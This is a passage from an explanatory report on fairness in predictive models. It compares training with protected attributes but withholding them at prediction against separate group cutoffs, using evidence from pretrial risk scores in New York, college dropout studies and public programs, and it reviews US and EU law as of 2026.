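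The harm to short-haired women does not carry over to plain withholding, which lacks the constraint that gives hair length its weight. In the simulation, past hiring depended only on experience, so with enough data an aware model would give no weight to gender or hair length. Removing gender would therefore change nothing. The short-haired woman with 12 years of experience would still be hired, the long-haired woman with 8 years would still be rejected, and the gap in hiring rates would stay the same.

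A withheld model can still harm individual members of a protected group in other ways. As the regression examples showed, a proxy effect sometimes raises a group's predictions, so removing it lowers them.

Withholding is better suited to the kind of bias in the master's applications. A gender input could in principle absorb the artificial discrimination, as with the biased scores that Isley and colleagues created, and averaging out gender would then remove it from the predictions. Lipton and colleagues did not try this. It might have raised the selection ratio without any constraint, and it would not have needed features that reveal gender.

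### Why reconstruction matters for histories

The two strategies also differ in whether they reward a network for inferring the group. Under a parity constraint, inferring race from the history helps the network adjust its predictions by race. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* found evidence of such inference in face classifiers. When race is an input in training, the network gains nothing more by inferring it from the grades, which is the sound part of the Berkeley hypothesis.

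Weak signals of a student's group add up over a long record, as they do in a browsing history. Suppose each event in a record, such as a course choice or an answer, has a feature that appears 55 percent of the time in one group and 45 percent in the other, independently of the other events. Guessing the group from one event is right 55 percent of the time. Guessing from the majority of 25 events is right about 69 percent of the time, and from the majority of 135 events about 88 percent. Berkeley's data average 24 enrollments per student, and Eedi's average about 134 answers per pupil.

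Real events are not independent, and many carry no group information, so accuracy would rise more slowly. The adversary in the knowledge-tracing audit found almost no group information despite the long records. But where histories reveal the group, a constrained sequence predictor could treat the same student differently over time. After one semester, it would have to rely on rough proxies, as the hiring rule relied on hair length, but after six it might infer the student's group well enough to approximate separate cutoffs for each group. A developer who checks only the average gap would miss this change.

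### The case for predicting without the attribute

Using separate cutoffs requires knowing each person's group when deciding. Many organizations do not have this information, and people may decline to give it. A blind predictor needs the attribute only for the people in the training data. In some settings, the law also forbids separate cutoffs.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating against an individual because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, according to the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*. Lawyers call such discrimination disparate treatment. A further provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of these characteristics. Employers therefore cannot legally use different cutoffs for each group on such tests, although that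 is the most accurate way to achieve parity.

Some vendors of hiring software advertise that they use protected attributes only in training, the legal scholar Pauline Kim reports in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. Kim argues that this timing should not decide whether a model is lawful. A developer who used race in training to find proxies and exclude a group would be discriminating intentionally, even if the finished model never received race as an input. Removing a feature because it is irrelevant or reflects stereotypes should be lawful. Between these cases, Kim considers the status of automated methods "quite uncertain", and thinks a model is more legally vulnerable the more it appears to aim for proportional outcomes. Kim argues that some uses of race in making predictions should be lawful too, for example if housing stability predicts reoffending less well for one group than for another.

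### US law in 2026

Kim wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, and the federal government has since taken a stricter view. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Disparate impact is the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. The office concluded that the existing federal guidelines on this doctrine are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions.

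According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A hiring model trained to equalize selection rates by race would seem to fit that description, even if it never receives an applicant's race. Training with race and withholding it at prediction, without a fairness constraint, is easier to defend because a developer can use this method to remove proxy effects without aiming for a particular racial balance. Researchers have made a related equal-protection argument for pretrial algorithms. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of training.

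The office relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had outscored others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the department lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. Kim argues that the case has little bearing on most changes to predictive models, because the firefighters had prepared for an announced test, whereas most models use data that already exist.

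*The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requested it, and is not a court ruling. Title VII still contains its disparate impact provisions.

A public university such as Berkeley must follow the Constitution's equal-protection guarantee and, if it receives federal funds, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations. The office also says that government decisions in which race played a role are subject to strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, citing *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting districts. It remains unclear how courts would apply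 this to a model that uses race only in training.

Credit law has moved in the same direction. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that a federal rule removed disparate impact from the main credit-discrimination regulation, effective July 21, 2026, though courts may disagree with the rule. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), lenders still cannot adopt neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, because that counts as intentional discrimination. The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws.

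In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argues that the law violates equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities.

Binns and Kirkham (2021) explain in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that a good motive is no defense to direct discrimination in the United Kingdom either. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic.

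### The end of Article 10(5) in the EU

EU data protection law generally prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion or health. Gender and age are not in this category. The AI Act's exception to this prohibition for correcting bias in high-risk systems was in Article 10(5) until July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a.

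Article 4a keeps the old conditions but covers more organizations. It now extends to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Besides strict necessity, these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- Security measures, pseudonymization and access controls protect the data.
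- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The article does not require the newly covered organizations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have duties concerning bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027 for many systems and on August 2, 2028 for those covered by EU product legislation. Providers can already use the exception to prepare.

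These conditions are easier to meet when training with an attribute than when using separate cutoffs. A developer can delete the training data on ethnicity and keep the finished model, whereas separate cutoffs require each new person's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. The ban on access by others could be an obstacle for designs like Zhang and colleagues', in which a trusted third party holds the sensitive records.

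Whether withholding works also matters for strict necessity. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, lists effectiveness, intrusiveness and reasonableness among the criteria for necessity. A developer who collects data on ethnicity only to supply it as an extra training input would have to show that this corrects bias, and the Berkeley result is weak evidence that it does.

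A system that doesn't use the protected attribute at prediction may still fall under the rules on sensitive data. Papageorgiou explains that the European Court of Justice reads these rules broadly, so ordinary data can count as sensitive if someone could infer a sensitive trait from them. Some scholars would limit this to intended or reliable inferences. On the Court's reading, a long student record that reveals ethnicity could be sensitive data even if the model never receives ethnicity.

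## Evidence from court, university and public-programme records

A developer who has to justify collecting data on ethnicity needs evidence from real records, but most studies of such records only compare models that use a protected attribute with models that never see it. This comparison measures the effect of deleting the attribute, not the effect of training with it and then giving everyone the same value at prediction. The main exception concerns defendants awaiting trial in New York City.

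### Missed court dates in New York

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, predicted whether defendants in New York City would miss a required court date. They chose this outcome because judges there decide at a defendant's first hearing whether to release him or require bail, and during the study period state law let them consider only the risk that he would not return to court.

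The researchers started with 1.46 million cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They kept those with male defendants who were Black or White and not Hispanic, removed cases that ended at the first hearing or had missing data, and were left with 379,048. They then dropped defendants who stayed in jail until trial, because nobody could observe whether they would have returned to court. The final sample has 264,379 cases, 76 percent of them with a Black defendant. Black defendants missed a court date in 16 percent of their cases and White defendants in 10 percent.

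The unaware model imitates the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent pretrial risk score from Arnold Ventures, which leaves out race. The model is a linear regression on eleven inputs, including age, earlier convictions and failures to appear, and the type of charge. It also includes average income in the county of arrest, although the real score excludes neighborhood and socioeconomic status. All the inputs correlated with race. For example, Black defendants had missed an average of 1.9 earlier court dates and White defendants 0.9, and 4 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of White defendants faced a drunk-driving charge.

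Yang and Dobbie measured proxy effects by fitting the regression with and without race and comparing the weights. With race included, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date than White defendants with the same inputs. Without race, the other weights captured part of this difference. A drunk-driving charge then lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, and ten more years of age lowered it by 2.8 points instead of 2.6.

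Suppose two men with the same criminal record are arrested in the same county. One is 45 and faces a drunk-driving charge. The other is 25 and faces a charge in the model's "other" category. The unaware model rates the older man's risk 12.8 points lower, and the model with race rates it 11.6 points lower. The extra 1.2 points are a proxy effect, because White defendants were older on average and more often faced this charge. With so much data, nearly all the shifts in weights between the two models were statistically significant, but only the one for drunk driving exceeded 0.2 points.

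### Two ways to remove the proxy effects

Yang and Dobbie's first remedy, "colorblinding inputs", is averaging out, the method Pope and Sydnor applied to unemployment data. Yang and Dobbie include race when they fit the regression, then predict every defendant's risk using the sample's average value for race. Every defendant therefore receives 76 percent of the 3.5 points, or about 2.7.

The second remedy, "minorities as whites", uses race only to choose the training data. Yang and Dobbie fit the regression to the 63,880 cases with White defendants and apply the resulting weights to everyone. A model with separate weights for each race would make the same predictions if the developer labeled every defendant White.

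The two remedies can give a defendant quite different predicted risks. Being ten years older lowers the predicted risk by 2.6 points under the first remedy but only 1.2 under the second. A property charge lowers it by 1.3 points under the first and raises it by 2.6 under the second. Training on one group leaves out three quarters of the defendants, and there are fewer White defendants with long records. It could still be the better choice if the data on the other group are less trustworthy. Yang and Dobbie suggest choosing the group whose inputs and outcomes are least likely to have been distorted by discrimination.

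Both remedies require data on race for training but ignore each person's race when predicting. Yang and Dobbie argue that the remedies respect constitutional equal protection because they stop race from influencing anyone's score, directly or through proxies. They compare this use of race to other official uses that courts have not treated as suspect, such as census questions. They knew of nobody using either remedy when they wrote. Their paper predates the stricter positions recently taken by the Supreme Court and the Justice Department.

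### How many more Black defendants would go home

Yang and Dobbie simulated a city that releases the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The table shows the results, in percentages, when the city releases half of all defendants. The release rates by race follow from the published shares and each group's size.

| Model | Black share of those released | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Missed a court date, among those released |
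|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 63.6 | 41.9 | 75.3 | 8.35 |
| Unaware | 69.5 | 45.8 | 63.1 | 8.38 |
| Averaged out | 70.4 | 46.4 | 61.3 | 8.40 |
| Trained on White defendants | 70.3 | 46.3 | 61.5 | 8.42 |

In this sample, removing race from the aware model made the largest difference and would lower the number of Black defendants detained by about 7,800. Compared with the resulting unaware model, averaging out race would lower that number by about 1,200 and training on White defendants by about 1,100, or roughly 1 percent each. The gap in release rates shrinks only from 17 points to about 15.

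Both methods are very slightly less accurate than the unaware model. Among the 132,000 defendants released, averaging out race would lead to about 26 more missed court dates, and training on White defendants would lead to about 53 more.

Yang and Dobbie estimate that, citywide, averaging out would have released 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years and training on White defendants 3,100 more. Both estimates appear to be about double what they should be. They equal the increase in the Black share of released defendants multiplied by 379,048, the total number of cases in the data that went past the first hearing. But only half of these defendants would be released at a release rate of 50 percent, so the increases would be about 1,700 and 1,500.

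The benefit also depends on how many people the city releases. At a release rate of 70 percent, averaging out raises the Black share of those released by 0.37 percentage points over the unaware model, while training on White defendants lowers it by 0.08. At 90 percent, averaging out raises the share by only 0.05 points. Training on White defendants raises it by 0.21, but the rate of missed court dates also rises, from 12.6 to 12.9 percent. When almost everyone is released, few defendants are close enough to the cutoff for a small change in weights to affect the decision.

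### What simulations on past records can show

The simulation is good evidence of how the four models differ, because all of them scored the same people and Yang and Dobbie checked the scores against the same outcomes. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a court adopted one of them.

The simulation included only defendants who had gone home before trial, either because a judge released them or because they paid bail. A model that "detains" half of them is selecting only from this group. Excluding jailed defendants removed 30 percent of the cases, probably including many of the hardest decisions. The records therefore can't show which jailed defendants a new model would have released, or how many of those would have returned to court.

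The missing cases can also distort the weights, as selective admission can in university records. If judges released Black defendants with long records only when a relative promised to bring them to court, and the data omitted the promise, the weight on race would be too low. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this selection problem, which affects pretrial risk scores in general, but do not correct for it.

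Neither remedy corrects inaccurate records. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, their longer criminal histories still count against them after race is averaged out. Yang and Dobbie say they know of no systematic way to correct such errors and recommend looking for inputs and outcomes that discrimination has distorted less. They define unwarranted disparities as those due to race itself or its proxies, so they do not regard the gap in release rates that remains after averaging as unwarranted. Someone who distrusts the records has reason to disagree with them about that gap.

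The simulation results also don't include error rates by race. The share of Black defendants among those released depends on both differences in behavior and prediction errors, so we can't tell from it whether the gaps in true positive and true negative rates narrowed.

In January 2020, a reform ended money bail and pretrial detention for nearly all misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies in New York. Misdemeanors made up 82 percent of New York City's arraignments in 2016, so a court today would apply a risk score to a much smaller and different set of defendants than before the reform.

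### College dropout with and without protected attributes

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, compared models that used protected attributes with models that did not, at one of the largest public universities in the United States. They did not test models trained with the attributes but used without them. Their data covered 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in online degree programs. They counted students as dropouts if they did not return the following fall. By this measure, 17 percent of the campus students and 41 percent of the online students dropped out.

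The models used information available after the first semester, such as high school grades, courses taken and college grades. The aware versions also received four protected attributes: gender, first-generation college status, underrepresented minority status and high financial need. Yu and colleagues trained logistic regression models and gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) on students who entered before fall 2018, and tested them on students who entered that fall. The table shows the results for the boosted trees in percent. A true positive is a student the model correctly predicted would drop out.

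| | Online, aware | Online, unaware | Campus, aware | Campus, unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8 | 75.6 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| TPR | 67.3 | 67.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| TNR | 82.4 | 82.3 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

None of the differences between aware and unaware models was statistically significant, and logistic regression gave the same result. The gaps between groups hardly changed either, so leaving out the attributes neither caused nor removed them. For campus students, both versions had unequal accuracy, TPR and TNR across all four attributes, with the clearest gaps in TPR.

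Yu and colleagues examined two possible reasons. The protected attributes might do little to predict who drops out, or they might already be predictable from the other inputs. The evidence mostly supported the first. A model with only the four attributes and their combinations scored 0.006 on a measure of fit where 0 means no better than predicting the average. Only gender was noticeably predictable from the other inputs, with scores of 0.16 online and 0.19 on campus.

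Adding the protected attributes slightly changed the students' ranking by dropout risk. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with high financial need moved down the list by an average of 60 places and the others moved up by 105, although students with high need had the higher dropout rate. Yu and colleagues found that the group with the higher dropout rate also moved down relative to the other group when they compared students by the other attributes. They regard this as a small gain in fairness.

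This may be the reversed case from the regression examples, in which the group with weaker records does better than those records suggest. If so, averaging over the protected attribute would remove the aware model's correction and could slightly widen the gap in predicted risk. Withholding the attribute at prediction might therefore have disadvantaged the students at this university whom it was supposed to help, though probably only slightly.

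### Four more sets of student records

In *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness* (2024), Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues ran similar comparisons on four public datasets: 12,411 engineering students in Colombia, 1,044 course records from secondary schools in Portugal, 480 school pupils mostly from Kuwait and Jordan, and 22,437 records of Open University students from OULAD. They define demographic features broadly, and in the Colombian data these include parents' occupations and whether the family owned a car.

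Demographic features improved predictions in some datasets when the models had no other inputs. When the inputs already included a student's earlier performance or study activity, adding demographic features made almost no difference to accuracy. In the Colombian data, the typical error fell from 14.5 to 14.4 points on an exam score. For the Open University students, accuracy with and without them was identical to two decimal places. Yet the models still used demographic features, which accounted for 8 to 32 percent of the total importance of all inputs.

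Cohausz and colleagues measured demographic parity by dividing the lowest group's rate of positive predictions by the highest group's. For exam and course scores, they compared average predictions instead. Omitting the demographic features left the average ratio almost unchanged in three datasets. In the smallest dataset, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.54 with logistic regression and from 0.42 to 0.59 with boosted trees. In the Portuguese data, omitting these features made predictions slightly less equal between students with short and long journeys to school. Even without demographic features, every dataset had at least one attribute with a ratio below 0.8, a common warning level.

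In one test, which resembles the deletion at Berkeley, the researchers trained linear models with demographic features, then removed those features and their weights without retraining. This changed the predicted label for 11 percent of the pupils in the smallest dataset and 33 percent of the Open University students. Predicted exam and course scores changed by an average of 0.97 points in Colombia and 0.28 in Portugal.

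Cohausz and colleagues take these changes as a sign that aware models are unfair, because the changes show that demographic features affect individual predictions. But a third of the labels is surprisingly many to change when the features added nothing to accuracy. The more likely cause is the shift in scores that deleting features can produce in any trained model. For the linear models, the researchers replaced each category with a number based on the average outcome of its members. Unless they centered these numbers at zero, removing them would move nearly every score in the same direction and push many students across the cutoff. They report neither accuracy nor group disparities after deletion, so we can't tell from this test whether deletion made predictions fairer.

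### Should demographic data be predictors or a check?

Researchers have made opposite recommendations based on the finding that demographic features add little to accuracy. Yu and colleagues favor including protected attributes, and Cohausz and colleagues advise against it.

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues make the fullest case against inclusion in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023). They want schools to collect demographic data and use them to check whether a model works equally well for each group, but not as model inputs. Commercial systems for American schools also differ on this point. The system in PowerSchool used demographic predictors, while those from BrightBytes and Infinite Campus did not.

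Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with how teachers use predictions. A school can try to improve attendance if a model flags a student for frequent absences, but it can't change the cause if the flag is based on race. A model that uses race or homelessness as an input may also give less weight to absences, because those attributes already account for part of the same risk. When support succeeds, attendance and grades improve but the demographic part of the score stays the same, so the model may keep overstating the risk.

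Baker and colleagues' other main argument is that a model can learn bias from the outcomes it is trained to predict. They recall an early study in which adding an unnamed demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. The researchers disclosed when they presented the work that the variable was race. Among students with the same assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group received lower course grades. Baker and colleagues see this as a clear case of a model learning instructors' bias. Telling the same instructors that these students are at greater risk could reinforce that bias.

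Supporters of inclusion answer that students' circumstances remain unequal when a model leaves out race. Two students with the same grades may face different obstacles, and a model that ignores those obstacles treats their grades as equivalent. Yu and colleagues argue that demographic predictors can capture such structural inequalities and that deliberately excluding them "can be construed as subscribing to a 'colorblind' ideology". In their own data, including the attributes did not reduce accuracy and slightly lowered the relative risk scores of groups with higher dropout rates. Supporters can also cite a 2018 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, in which models of college grades performed substantially better when they included race.

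Baker and colleagues respond that other studies found no such improvement, perhaps because the models in those studies had many more inputs. They accept that a model without race can lead a school to blame students for the effects of racism, for example by treating suspensions as a neutral fact. But they think a model with race can also mislead a school into believing that a group's poor results come from its culture or are beyond the school's control.

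Much of this disagreement depends on how the prediction is used. Averaging out race would answer some objections from both sides, because the model could use race in training to account for biased grading without using a student's own race to predict their grade. In the course-grade example, it would predict similar grades for students with similar work. That would be fairer if the college used the predictions to award places in an honors program. It could do harm if the college used them to offer help, because the model would understate the risk for the students whose instructors were about to mark them down.

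### Four public programs

Lamba and colleagues tested removing a protected attribute in four programs. In each, a model ranked people, buildings or projects by risk, and the program could help or inspect only those at the top of the list. The researchers compared the true positive rates (TPR) of two groups and tested each model on data from after its training period.

| Program | Outcome to predict | Number in data | Attribute removed | Effect of removal on fairness |
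|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 61,192 | Race | Slightly worse |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 4,593 | Median income | None |
| Support for school students in El Salvador | Not returning the next year | 801,242 | Age relative to grade | Somewhat better |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | Project not funded within four months | 210,310 | Poverty level | Somewhat better |

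The original models were 30 to 100 percent more likely to find actual cases in one group than in the other. Removing the attribute did not eliminate the disparity in any program. In El Salvador, precision, the share of listed students who did not return, also fell moderately with the improvement. A student who is old for their grade has often repeated a year, so age itself is probably a useful warning sign.

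These are again comparisons of aware and unaware models, so they give no direct evidence on withholding. They do show that the effect of omission in one program does not reliably predict its effect in another. Only methods with separate cutoffs for each group consistently removed the disparities, and they did so without appreciable loss of precision. This agrees with Lipton and colleagues' proof that separate cutoffs have an advantage for selection rates.

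### Why proxy effects differ in size

Regression theory explains both why the results vary and why comparing aware with unaware models is not enough. As in the earlier formulas, c is the difference in outcomes between groups with the same inputs, and R measures how well the inputs predict the group. Deleting the attribute and retraining changes the gap in average predictions by c × (1 − R). Averaging the attribute out instead changes the gap by a further c × R, which is the part due to proxies.

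In New York, c was 3.5 points. We can estimate from the published averages and weights that the predicted risk of Black and White defendants differed by 5 to 6 points in the aware model, about 2.4 in the unaware model and about 2.1 after averaging out race. Proxies thus restored only about a tenth of the difference removed by leaving out race. The proxy effects were small compared with the direct effect of race, although Yang and Dobbie describe them as "substantial".

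Small proxy effects still changed decisions in New York because the defendants' scores were close together. The aware model explained only 4.5 percent of the variation in missed court dates, which implies a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points in predicted risk. A change of even 1 point can therefore move many people past the cutoff, and with hundreds of thousands of cases this affects more than a thousand defendants. As in the college dropout study, race added almost nothing to accuracy, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed these effects.

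At the university, both c and R seem to have been small for most attributes. The protected attributes were only weakly related to dropout and, except for gender, were hard to predict from the other inputs. The proxy effect, which is the product of c and R, must then have been close to zero, so withholding would have had almost nothing to remove.

An aware and an unaware model can also agree when the proxy effect is large, because the other inputs then reveal the group almost perfectly. This may have happened with the San Jose housing inspections. The model had 1,657 features, including house prices and census data, which could probably stand in for the median income that Lamba and colleagues removed. The lack of change could therefore mean that there was no proxy effect or that it was very strong, and telling these apart would require a model that averages out income.
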